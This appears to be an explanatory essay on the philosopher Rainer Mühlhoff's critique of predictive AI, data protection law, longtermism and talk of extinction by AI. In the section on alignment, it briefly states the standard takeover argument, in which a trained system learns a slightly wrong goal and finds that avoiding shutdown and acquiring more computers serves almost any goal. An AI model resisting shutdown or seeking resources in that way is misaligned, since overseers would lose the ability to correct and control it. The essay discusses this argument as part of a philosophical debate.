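# Rainer Mühlhoff's Critique of Longtermism, Effective Altruism and Predictive AI

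## Who is Rainer Mühlhoff, and how does he approach AI?

Rainer Mühlhoff, born in 1982, is a German philosopher and mathematician who holds the chair in the ethics of artificial intelligence at the University of Osnabrück. He studies AI in terms of power, asking who gains it, who loses it, and how the ordinary use of apps and websites contributes to it. Some of his work examines predictive AI, systems that estimate unknown or future facts about a person by comparing their data with data from many others. He also studies ideas current in the technology industry, including longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), and draws connections between those ideas and the far right.

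### From mathematics to the ethics of AI

According to the biography on his website, Mühlhoff has a mathematics diploma from Leipzig, with a 2008 thesis in mathematical physics and minors in theoretical physics and computer science. He then took a second degree in Berlin, in philosophy, gender studies and German literature. He has also worked as a programmer and a management consultant. He received his doctorate from the Free University of Berlin in 2016, with a thesis on affect and power in Spinoza and Foucault. He then held research posts in Berlin, first at a centre for the study of emotion in society and then at one for the science of intelligence. *Professor of Ethics of AI at Osnabrück University* (Mühlhoff, 2021) announced his move to the chair, which he took up that August. He spent the winter of 2025–26 as a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute.

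His writing on AI took shape around 2020. The bibliography dblp lists an article from that year on "human-aided" AI, the idea behind much of his later work, and a co-written German paper on data protection in coronavirus contact-tracing apps. The German paper's title translates roughly as "The procedure goes far beyond 'the app'", a theme that continues in his later work. In 2021 he published a paper on predictive privacy, his term for protecting people from having sensitive facts about them inferred from other people's data. He then published a German book, *Die Macht der Daten* ("The Power of Data"), in 2023.

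Mühlhoff published two books in 2025. *The Ethics of AI*, from Bristol University Press, began as a textbook version of his Osnabrück lectures and sets out his method and his account of prediction. *AI and the New Fascism*, a short paperback released in July by the German publisher Reclam, presents his political argument to general readers. An expanded German edition followed in June 2026, a French one in September and an English one in November.

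### Critique first, normativity second

The 2021 paper on predictive privacy had the subtitle "Towards an Applied Ethics of Data Analytics", but four years later Mühlhoff no longer wanted the label "applied ethics". As he describes it, applied ethics takes a general moral theory, such as utilitarianism or an ethics of duty, and applies it to a particular field like medicine or business. He grants that this has worked in medicine but argues that it fails with AI, because digital technology already shapes how people work, learn, argue and govern, and so also shapes the deliberation that the ethicist wants to apply to it.

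His standard example of the failure is the trolley problem in writing about self-driving cars, where a car is about to crash and can only "choose" whom to hit. The puzzle involves one agent making one decision at one moment, so nobody working on it has to ask who builds such systems, what business model pays for them, or who is worse off when millions of people use them.

He makes a related but more careful complaint about research on bias. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software performed especially badly on dark-skinned women, a pattern that testers can miss if they check for sex and skin colour separately. Mühlhoff counts this work among his inspirations, but he worries that if the finding leads only to a repair, the researchers have given the company free bug reports and nobody asks whether automated face analysis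 should be used on the public at all.

Mühlhoff calls his order of work "critique first, normativity second". For him, critique means asking how an arrangement came to look natural or inevitable, and whose interests that appearance serves. His main method is genealogy, borrowed from Nietzsche and Foucault, which means writing the history of an idea as a history of struggles that some parties won. He applies it first to the term "AI" itself. In the manifesto that closes the book, he notes that people now attach the term to projects that had plainer technical names ten years earlier, and that the new label sells products and attracts funding. He is especially suspicious of what he calls "genius AI", the picture of an intelligence inside a single machine that we encounter as an agent.

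The second step is normativity, which means saying what is good or bad and what ought to happen. Mühlhoff insists on this step against some of his own allies. Scholars in the tradition of Foucault often stop at taking ideas apart, which he thinks leaves political judgement to people with fewer scruples. The manifesto calls for judging which descriptions of a technology help people see what is wrong with it and which proposals for regulating it deserve support. It also lists the questions he would ask about any new system, such as who will benefit, who will gain power, who gets a hearing and what business model drives the innovation.

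This approach has a drawback, which he partly admits. He writes that he hopes to convince sympathetic readers and build alliances among people who already share his concern, not to win over sceptics by tight argument. Readers who doubt that AI concentrates power in harmful ways will therefore find that he asserts some premises he needed to defend. For example, he calls the debate over whether AI can really think or feel practically irrelevant, since what matters is that people hand decisions to machines and that somebody profits. He may be right that AI systems are not conscious, sentient or capable of moral action, but he states this flatly despite having dismissed the debate.

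### Human-Aided AI: the case of the tagged photograph

Mühlhoff replaces the idea of genius AI with Human-Aided AI. On this view, an AI system consists of people as well as chips and software, and it works by capturing the cognitive skills of its users and workers. Mühlhoff develops this concept through the history of face tagging on Facebook.

Tagging means marking a face in an uploaded photograph and linking it to that person's account. In 2007 interface researchers observed that most users avoided annotating their pictures. In 2010 Facebook announced Tag Suggestions, which put a short list of likely names next to each face, so that the user only had to pick one. Facebook also made tagging social by notifying the tagged friend, who could then share the picture. Other friends saw it, and being tagged became a small sign of belonging.

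A tag that a user makes as a friendly gesture also gives a machine-learning system a label, which is a confirmed pairing of a face with a name. A model that recognises faces needs very many of these pairings. They are expensive if a company has to pay people to make them, but Facebook's users made them for free. The labels also improved Facebook's tag suggestions, which made tagging easier and so produced more labels. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng calls this kind of loop the "virtuous cycle of AI". Facebook bought the face-recognition start-up Face.com in 2012 and announced its own high-performing system, DeepFace, in 2014.

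In a later version of the feature, from 2017, Facebook told users when its software thought it had found them in someone else's photograph. A dialogue box let them accept the tag, decline it, or say that they were not the person shown. The company presented this as a gain for privacy. But accepting and declining both confirmed that the software had the right face, and the third option reported an error, so Facebook could use any answer to check its system. Mühlhoff says that this was "presumably" the real purpose. He is right to hedge, because he infers the motive from the design and has no internal document to confirm it.

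Users got labelled albums and some attention from friends, while Facebook got a valuable technology and the ability to identify faces on a huge scale. American civil society groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission as early as 2011, and Mühlhoff holds that the company for years played down how it used people's pictures and tags.

He draws three theses from this and similar cases. First, most commercial AI rests on business models that place users inside computing networks and draw on their mental abilities. Second, problems in machine learning tend to become problems of interface design, because engineers who lack training data have to get people to produce it. Third, such systems convert differences in power into computing power. He illustrates the third thesis mainly with paid piecework. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, allows a program to send out small tasks that people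 complete for a few cents each, and OpenAI used Kenyan workers, hired through a firm called Sama, to annotate data for its language models. Tens of thousands of moderators review the posts that users flag on social media. Journalists and researchers have found post-traumatic stress among these moderators, whose decisions also serve as training data for the automatic filters.

The tagging story is good evidence for the theses because every step in the loop is visible. It is weaker support for his broader claim that human input is a permanent part of data-driven AI, not just a stage in building it. His reasoning is sound for search engines and face recognition, where the model has to keep up with changing news and new faces. But a program that masters a board game by playing against itself does not need new labels from people. Mühlhoff could reply that Human-Aided AI is a way of looking at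 any system, not a type of system. That would answer the objection but make the idea harder to test. The first thesis is also a factual claim about "most commercial AI", and it could turn out false as training methods change.

### Why users take part, and who is responsible

Mühlhoff draws on Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher and historian of prisons, medicine and sexuality, to explain why Facebook's users tagged their friends without being forced to. Foucault thought that power runs through relations between people, so that everyone exercises a little of it, and he asked what larger patterns these relations form. He also held that power makes people into subjects of a certain kind. Norms, institutions and habits shape what people want and how they see themselves, and their free choices then tend to maintain the same power relations. Mühlhoff applies this process, "subjectification",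 to interfaces. People who tag a friend do want to, but years of using the platform have helped form that desire.

Mühlhoff distinguishes this soft "capture" of users from the "subordination" of click-workers, who do the work out of economic need and whose tastes and habits matter much less. Neither he nor Foucault thinks the shaping is complete. People can notice how their habits came about and begin to resist, which is why Mühlhoff emphasizes self-criticism.

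This account is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of blame, because no individual can create a face-recognition system by tagging or prevent one by refusing to tag. Mühlhoff compares this to climate change, where harm also comes from habits that very many people share. He rejects the idea that responsibility is "distributed" in individual shares that could be calculated and added up. He argues that the common pattern of behaviour makes the system possible, and that this pattern cannot be divided into separate contributions.

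He turns instead to the political theorists Hannah Arendt and Iris Marion Young. Young's example is housing. Landlords, estate agents, buyers and tenants each pursue their own ends, mostly within accepted rules, and together they leave poorer people without a decent place to live. Looking back for someone to blame doesn't help. Following Arendt, Young describes a forward-looking political responsibility, in which people who take part in such arrangements, and usually benefit from them, must monitor the effects and act together to change the arrangements.

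Arendt and Young were thinking chiefly of states and other organised institutions, and Mühlhoff adapts their ideas to private companies and to users who each believe they are acting alone. Young called such people a "serial collectivity", a term she developed from Jean-Paul Sartre, because they behave in parallel without sharing an identity or a goal. For Mühlhoff, taking responsibility means turning the series into a political community. He asks readers to act as citizens and press for strong regulation of the data industry, not to delete Google from their phones. He also warns against policies that shift the task onto consumers through nudges and appeals to behave better.

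Telling users that they are accomplices is risky because a company might gladly share the blame with them. Mühlhoff answers that responsibility here means a duty to act, not guilt. The manifesto says much less about which laws should follow from this duty.

### The terms of the dispute

Mühlhoff's criticism of the technology industry's ideas uses several terms that have settled meanings outside his work. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Longtermism, in its strong version, makes improving the far future the foremost moral priority, while the weaker version makes it one key priority among others. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of mental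 work. Alignment is the task of making AI systems act according to human aims and values.

Predictive AI can estimate something that has yet to happen, such as an illness or an accident, or something already true that the operator does not know, such as whether a job applicant is pregnant. Operators use these estimates to sort people into groups and treat the groups differently, for instance in advertising, hiring, insurance or border control.

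Mühlhoff claims that anyone who holds a trained model can estimate private facts about almost anyone else, cheaply and at scale, and that privacy law does little to limit this power because it is built around individuals' control over their own data. He also claims that longtermism, effective altruism and talk of extinction by AI draw attention away from present harms and help connect the technology industry to the far right. The publisher's description of the English edition, which Literal's *AI and the New Fascism* reproduces, goes further, tying longtermism and AGI to the eugenic thought of the early twentieth century.

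In both claims, Mühlhoff judges AI by the power it gives and who receives it. This standard explains his unusual use of the word "alignment". In the manifesto he sets aside the problem of aligning machines and asks how to align the companies that build and deploy them, which to him means democratic regulation. The same standard explains why he discussed his two subjects together in an hour on Swiss television in November 2026. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, Mühlhoff (2026) lists the themes of that conversation as the growing ties between technology companies and the state, the fascist tendencies around influential figures in AI, and AI itself as a *Menschensortiertechnologie*, a technology for sorting people.

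## What does he think is wrong with predicting things about people?

Mühlhoff objects to predictive AI because it lets organisations act on private facts that people have never disclosed. In 2012 it became known that some American retailers were trying to identify pregnant customers from their purchases. The retailers had purchase histories from loyalty programmes and credit cards, and they could tell which customers had been pregnant because those customers later bought baby products. A model trained on these histories found early signs of pregnancy, which the retailers could then look for in anyone else's purchases. Mühlhoff (2021) uses the case in *Predictive privacy* to show how a company can use data from some people to learn something about others.

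Social media companies can do this on a much larger scale. In *AI systems as Prediction Machines*, a chapter of *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff supposes that a small share of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation in their profiles. One per cent of two billion users is 20 million people, enough to train a model that links orientation to the pages people like. The company can then apply the model to everyone who left the question blank. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that likes allow such predictions and also help to predict religion, political views and drug use.

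Mühlhoff calls this ability prediction power, and he thinks it is dangerous even before anyone uses it. He compares models to guns, since states regulate making and owning guns as well as using them. Platform companies have most of this power. They offer free services to the public and sell advertisers, lenders, insurers and employers access to predictions.

He interprets the Cambridge Analytica scandal this way. The consultancy, which worked for Ted Cruz and Donald Trump before the 2016 US election, obtained data that the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had gathered through a personality quiz on Facebook. Mühlhoff thinks the leak mattered less than the chance to predict the personalities of millions of people who never took the quiz. He mistakenly writes that about 80 million people volunteered for the quiz. Only about 270,000 installed the app, which also collected data about their friends.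 He also writes that the firm could manipulate the vote of any Facebook user, right after conceding that nobody has established what its models could do.

### A third kind of threat

Under the 2021 definition, someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by predicting sensitive information about them, without their knowledge or against their will, from the data of many other people. The prediction must also lead to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom. Sensitive information includes information about health and politics, as well as business estimates such as credit risk, because these affect what a person can obtain.

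Mühlhoff's 2023 paper *Predictive privacy*, his second with that main title, loosened the last condition, so that a prediction need only be able to lead to unequal treatment. It also added a collective definition, in which predictive privacy is the level of protection a whole community has against the predictive capacities of large data processors.

The 2023 paper compares prediction with two older threats to privacy. The first is intrusion, such as targeted surveillance, hacking and the theft of records, which has worried people since computers began to store personal data in the 1960s. The second is re-identification, which became prominent in the 1990s after Massachusetts released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the voter register to find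 the governor's record. She didn't have to break into anything, but her method could only find people who were in the database and facts that somebody had recorded. A predictive model can estimate unrecorded facts about people who were never in the data, and can do so for millions of people at almost no extra cost.

### From a group to a person

A predictive model usually gives a probability, such as a 65% chance that a defendant will reoffend, but a judge has to either release the defendant or not. Mühlhoff calls the step from a statistic about many people to a judgement about one person the "prediction gap". He thinks taking this step violates a person's dignity and autonomy, because the decision-maker treats them as if they had already done what similar people tend to do. The person loses the chance to be an exception, even where the outcome depends on their own choices.

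An invented example shows who this harms. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain pattern of clicks have an illness, and that an employer rejects all 1,000 applicants who show the pattern, none of whom supplied the data that trained the model. If the same rate holds among the applicants, the employer wrongly treats 700 of them as ill. The other 300 are ill, and the employer uses an illness they had not disclosed against them.

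The example also doesn't fit Mühlhoff's usual account of the gap, which is that the operator bets on the most likely outcome. Here each applicant is most likely healthy, but the employer rejects them because hiring a sick person looks expensive. The same is true of Erin, a fictional job applicant in *The Ethics of AI* who has a predicted 20% chance of abusing drugs or alcohol. The employer can reject Erin because the risk seems not worth taking, without believing that she has a problem. The dispute is then about how much risk employers should have to accept to treat people fairly, which no theory of statistics can settle.

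Mühlhoff nevertheless rests part of his case on such a theory. For frequentists, a probability describes how often something happens over many repetitions, so it gives no information about Erin herself. For Bayesians, it measures how strongly someone with incomplete information should believe something, so it can apply to a single case. He argues that machine learning has moved science and business from the first view towards the second. This contrast is too sharp, because a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is about tomorrow, yet anyone can test the forecaster by counting how often it rains after such forecasts. Doctors and loan officers also have to act on uncertain knowledge about one person. Mühlhoff accepts that bank advisers and recruiters did so long before AI, and says the automation and the scale are new.

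### Privacy or discrimination?

Mühlhoff thinks a wrong prediction can violate privacy as much as a correct one, so all 1,000 applicants have a complaint. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "privacy", since the employer has misjudged the 700 healthy applicants without uncovering any secret about them. But European data protection law covers more than secrets. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the special protection for data on matters such as health and sexuality applies whether or not the information is correct. This gives Mühlhoff good legal support for disregarding accuracy, though "data protection" describes the interest of the 700 better than "privacy" does.

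Another objection is that the real wrong here is discrimination, since his definition covers a prediction only if it leads, or could lead, to unequal treatment. A ban on rejecting applicants for a real or supposed illness would protect everyone in the example. Mühlhoff replies that models can sort people by patterns that match no category in discrimination law. He also points out that victims can rarely identify or prove what happened to them, and wants to control models before they do harm. These are good reasons to supplement discrimination law, but privacy adds a separate objection only for the 300 applicants who had kept their illness to themselves.

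Group privacy, another proposed protection, is associated with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and would give rights to the temporary groups that algorithms sort people into. Mühlhoff objects that models do not always form such groups and that a prediction can harm a single person. He is more interested in the people whose data train the model, and he says they have a duty to protect others.

He is less fair to the "right to reasonable inferences" proposed by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. The 2023 paper presents it as protection from false or inaccurate predictions, but Wachter and Mittelstadt would also make companies explain in advance why their data are an acceptable basis for an inference, and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision. The employer in the example would struggle to explain either. This right would give a rejected applicant something definite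 to demand, which Mühlhoff's concept does not yet do. But it would not stop anyone from building the model or passing it on.

### Where the GDPR stops

Mühlhoff's legal argument is about this earlier period in a model's life cycle. He divides the life cycle into three stages and illustrates them with an imagined psychiatric project that predicts depression from speech recordings.

In the first stage, patients agree to share recordings and treatment records, and the researchers train a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, but the researchers can get consent fairly easily, and they can train the model on anonymous records. In the second stage, the trained model is a large set of numbers. If nobody can recover information about the patients from those numbers, the model counts as anonymous too, and the GDPR does not restrict its sale or publication.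 The researchers could pass it to a firm that analyses video job interviews. In the third stage, the firm applies the model to a job applicant. The GDPR applies again, but an applicant who refuses consent may lose the chance of a job.

Consent works badly here because each patient's choice also affects strangers. Even if many people refuse, little may change. Mühlhoff notes that halving the number of drivers roughly halves the exhaust from cars, but half of a platform's users may still supply enough data to train a model that the company applies to everyone.

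Mühlhoff assumes that trained models are anonymous, which makes the legal gap at the second stage look somewhat wider than it is. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that authorities must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. But it also accepted that the GDPR does not cover operating a model if that involves no personal data, even when the developer broke the law in training it, so a gap remains.

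This also explains his hostility to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for the people in a dataset. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that can run on either. For every set S of possible results, the guarantee requires that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When the parameter ε is small, a differentially private result reveals very little about whether any particular person's data was included. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, a post on his website, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy an "antagonist" of predictive privacy. He argues that people hand over data because they are promised anonymity, and companies then use that data to make predictions about others. He adds that the industry seems to promote the method for this reason, but he gives no evidence of this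 motive.

Differential privacy was not meant to prevent such predictions. In their 2014 textbook, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a smoker whose insurance costs more after a study links smoking to cancer. This harm would have occurred whether or not the smoker took part in the study, so differential privacy's guarantee still holds. A hospital could use differential privacy to protect its patients and a separate rule to protect the people whom the model will later assess. The two protections conflict mainly because, under the GDPR, making a model more anonymous also makes it easier to sell without restriction.

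### Recruiting patients on Facebook

Mühlhoff's most detailed case concerns clinical trials, which he studied with Theresa Willem of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Medical researchers increasingly look for participants through social media. TUM's announcement of the study, *New publication*, mentions people with rare diseases and others who are hard to reach. An earlier review that Willem co-wrote lists low cost and access to marginalised groups among the promised benefits.

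Suppose researchers pay an online platform to advertise a trial for people with type 2 diabetes, perhaps specifying target ages or locations. The platform's software picks the users most likely to respond, records who pauses, clicks or signs up, and uses these reactions to improve its next choices. *The Ethics of AI* argues that the researchers' campaign thereby helps the platform build a model that can estimate whether any user has diabetes, including users who never see the advertisement.

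Mühlhoff supports this with a 2018 study that sought cannabis users through Facebook. The researchers reported that the targeting was poor at first but improved markedly within days. *Social Media Advertising for Clinical Studies* (Mühlhoff and Willem 2023) concludes that such advertising is unsuitable for recruiting patients, especially vulnerable ones, until the law sufficiently regulates how companies process usage data and train predictive models.

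The cannabis study shows that the platform learned who would respond to an advertisement, which is not the same as learning who uses cannabis. People might click on a diabetes advertisement, for example, because a parent has the disease. Mühlhoff calls it "safe to assume" that platforms reuse these models for insurance, credit or hiring, but he documents no case of this. The study identifies a serious risk that researchers and ethics committees had neglected, but it is weaker support for giving up a method that may be the best way to find people with a rare disease.

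### Why correcting bias is not enough

Mühlhoff also argues that predictions help produce what they predict. Getting the job may help Erin stay away from drugs, so if the employer rejects her, the prediction becomes more likely to come true. Police who patrol an area because a model predicted crime there will record more minor offences, even if nobody's behaviour changes. An employer also learns how well its new staff perform but not how well the rejected applicants would have done, so many of its mistakes stay hidden. Mühlhoff illustrates these effects but doesn't measure them. Some predictions have the opposite effect, since a patient who hears of a high risk of diabetes may change their diet and avoid it.

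These effects add to his doubts about work that only repairs biased software. Engineers can reduce some errors, but an accurate model can still do harm if it directs the best offers to people who are already well off. He expresses a company's interest in a formula:

ΔP = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) · Vᵢ

Here Aᵢ is 1 if an insurer's new model accepts customer i and 0 if it rejects them, Bᵢ is the old system's decision, and Vᵢ is the profit or loss the customer would bring. The sum, ΔP, is the extra profit from the new model. Mühlhoff concludes that the insurer will correct an old bias only if doing so is profitable. He is right, because the insurer maximises only profit. He suggests that the reason is the formula's comparison of the new system with the old one, but the old decisions are fixed, so subtracting them does not change which new model earns the most.

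His historical example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants. Among those who reoffended, it wrongly rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as low risk.

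Mühlhoff blames a lack of feedback. Courts find out when a released person reoffends and comes back, but they cannot find out whether a person in prison would have stayed out of trouble. This makes such tools harder to improve, but it does not explain ProPublica's figures, which depend on knowing who did not reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave a better explanation in 2017, when she showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both must produce unequal error rates. Her result supports Mühlhoff's view that engineers cannot settle what is fair. He would abolish these tools in any case, because the circumstances that raise a person's risk, such as poverty and past discrimination, are unequally spread between races.

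### Limiting what models are for

With the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, Mühlhoff proposes "purpose limitation for models". Developers would have to state a model's purpose before training it, and that purpose would have to be compatible with the one they collected the data for. The limit would still apply after the data was anonymised, and it would bind anyone who later obtained the model. A hospital's depression model could then be used for diagnosis but not for hiring. Mühlhoff also suggests that a public authority could register and approve models in advance, and that affected groups could demand information about a model or have it deleted.

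Transformative Private Law, a legal blog, has published a related argument that harms from profiling and targeting are collective and need collective redress. But the argument concerns GDPR violations, so it would not help against an anonymous model that nobody has used unlawfully.

EU law has moved partway towards Mühlhoff's position by regulating particular uses of prediction. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, such as sexual orientation from a partner's name. Mühlhoff had complained that companies could escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by adding a token human. The court made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Digital Services Act bars online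 platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, but it does not stop them from training predictive models.

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on systems for hiring, credit scoring and health insurance, and a company that converts another system to one of these uses takes on the provider's duties. The act set August 2026 as their start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and narrowing the definition of personal data, which would leave more data outside the GDPR. None of these laws limits the use of a trained model to the purpose for which people gave their data.

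The closest precedent is the European Health Data Space, which became law in 2025. It will let researchers reuse health records for approved purposes and forbids using them to deny people jobs or insurance. The 2023 paper described the plans for it as a welcome step in this direction. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want similar limits on the reuse of trained models.

Strict limits could hold back medicine. Researchers who find that a depression model also detects early Parkinson's disease would need to show that the new use is compatible with the old one, or go back to the patients. Mühlhoff's definition of a predictive model also includes simple statistical formulas, and once a journal has published one, nobody can control who uses it. He accepts that some predictions benefit patients, and that a patient may reasonably give up some predictive privacy for a better diagnosis. He and Ruschemeier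 also expect that people will donate data more readily if they know an insurer or employer can never use the resulting model. That is plausible, but they give no figures showing that the extra donations would make up for the research that the limits prevent.

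## Why does he reject longtermism, effective altruism and warnings of extinction by AI?

Mühlhoff wants governments to regulate the predictive models that already affect people's jobs, loans and medical care. He thinks too much of the debate about AI is about whether a superintelligent machine will save humanity or destroy it. He has four objections to the debate about superintelligence, which need to be tested separately. He argues that it misdescribes AI, that it distracts people from present harm, that it serves AI companies whether or not the predictions are true, and that the longtermist ethics behind some of it can excuse injustice now.

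### Genius AI and what it hides

In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff traces the picture he calls genius AI to the way people used early computers. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. This setup encouraged people to imagine intelligence as something hidden behind the terminal. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

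Mühlhoff calls the underlying assumption "locationism", the belief that intelligence is located in whatever one is interacting with. He contrasts it with the history of image search. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and his colleagues released an online game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored points by typing the same word. Within four months almost 14,000 players had produced nearly 1.3 million labels for about 290,000 images. Google acquired the game in 2006 and used it to label its own images. People who then searched for a picture of a dog relied on those players' judgement as well as on Google's computers, though nothing they interacted with looked like an agent.

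Mühlhoff argues that people who think of AI as robots and chatbots overlook the faceless software that ranks job applicants or sets insurance terms, although these systems affect millions of people every day.

### Why he sets alignment aside

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave morally, and it includes the problem of alignment. Mühlhoff thinks machine ethicists mistakenly accept the idea of genius AI because they treat the machine as a moral agent, and he links the same mistake to "fantasies" of an AI takeover. He writes that he "will sidestep" these ideas rather than try to refute them, because he objects that picturing AI as an agent is harmful and does not want to debate whether it is philosophically correct.

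Mühlhoff therefore does not answer the usual argument for taking an AI takeover seriously. Developers train a system to do well at some task, and it may learn a goal that differs slightly from the one they intended. If the system can plan, it may also find that avoiding shutdown or gaining access to more computers helps with almost any goal. This argument does not require the machine to be conscious or morally responsible, so Mühlhoff's denial that AI systems have these qualities does not count against it.

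His own philosophy of technology gives the argument some support. He criticises the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld, who hold that machines have no minds and conclude that people should treat them as mere tools. Mühlhoff agrees that machines have no minds but replies that nobody can control a technology and its social effects at will. He claims in his manifesto that an invention "creates its own objectives and realities". He means social effects, but a researcher who worries about losing control of AI could accept the whole passage.

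### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Mühlhoff's website carries the publisher's announcement of *AI and the New Fascism* under the title *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*. The announcement includes the question of why speculation about "salvation or annihilation through AI" distracts the public from the harm AI is already causing, which presupposes that it does.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption in a 2025 article in *PNAS*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then reported how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe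 but did not lower concern about immediate harms such as bias. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

This is good evidence against the claim that extinction headlines make ordinary people care less about present harm. However, the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they could not show the effects of years of news coverage or how officials divide their time.

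The distraction argument is more plausible when applied to officials. The British government's international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on the most advanced models. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Yet a month later the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which covers hiring and credit scoring as well as "systemic risks" from the most capable models. Lawmakers can evidently deal with both subjects, so Mühlhoff would need to show that a specific measure against present harm failed because of the attention given to extinction.

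### Who gains from the belief

Mühlhoff also argues that beliefs about AI have effects even when they are false. If enough people believe that machines can decide or evaluate, organisations will probably use them for these tasks, even if philosophers disagree. He therefore asks who gains when people hand these tasks over to machines.

Many critics have the same suspicion about companies that warn about their own products. In September 2026 several AI companies called for slower development of new models, and Lagozinski (2026) reported in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* that experts doubted their altruism. Two weeks later, Stoppel (2026) described in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* critics who thought the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were being calculating when they presented apocalyptic scenarios. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is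 also advertising that power, and rules that only rich companies can afford to follow may keep out competitors.

But a warning can be true even if someone has a motive for giving it. A company that builds flood defences profits from flood forecasts, which may still be right. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, also signed it.

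Such warnings do not always suit the industry, either. In 2024, campaigners who worried about catastrophic risk supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", which is roughly Mühlhoff's own field, among the enemies of progress.

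Mühlhoff could accept all this, since he says he wants to know what effects a belief has and whom it benefits. But a government deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe also needs to know how likely the catastrophe is, and it cannot learn that from a history of the belief.

### The longtermist calculation

The fourth objection is ethical. Mokre summarises it in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, a review that shares the book's German title. If a life in a thousand years counts as much as a life today, and spreading through the galaxy would produce many more lives, then almost any present injustice that speeds up that growth can seem acceptable.

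The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set out the standard calculation in their 2021 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, although they are mainly concerned with preventing catastrophes, not with speeding up growth. They first estimate how many people will live after us. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future people. The paper's main estimate is 10²⁴, because it allows for some chance that humans will settle space or that digital minds will exist. This estimate is an average weighted by probability, so enormous outcomes dominate it even when they are very unlikely. For instance, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁶ lives adds 10²⁴ to the total.

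Greaves and MacAskill then assume a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. The spending then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Since $1 billion is 10⁷ times $100, the expected number of lives saved per $100 is

N × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁷,

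where N is the expected number of future people.

| Estimate of N | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion |

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives. On their main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety is worth more than a hundred times as many lives as there are people on Earth today. By this measure, a fund to compensate people whom a predictive system had wrongly refused welfare would always rank below AI safety.

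Greaves and MacAskill limit what follows from these numbers. Their argument about what people ought to do applies only to decisions, such as choosing a charity, where the stakes are very high, personal sacrifices are comparatively small and no serious moral constraint applies, such as a ban on violating someone's rights. The argument therefore does not permit a government to harm people for the sake of the future, and the summary of longtermism as a licence for almost any injustice is unfair. A more accurate objection, and still a serious one, is that the argument can justify leaving people without help when doing so does not violate their rights.

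The arithmetic also has a weakness that does not depend on anyone's politics. David Thorstad, a philosopher who studies longtermism, pointed out in 2023 that the huge numbers depend on humanity becoming very safe after the present dangers. If the risk of extinction instead stays at r in every century, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average. With v lives per century, the expected number of lives is therefore v/r. For 10 billion lives per century and a risk of 20%, that is only 50 billion. The same $1 billion would then save 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100, which is about twice what malaria nets achieve, down from a trillion per $100.

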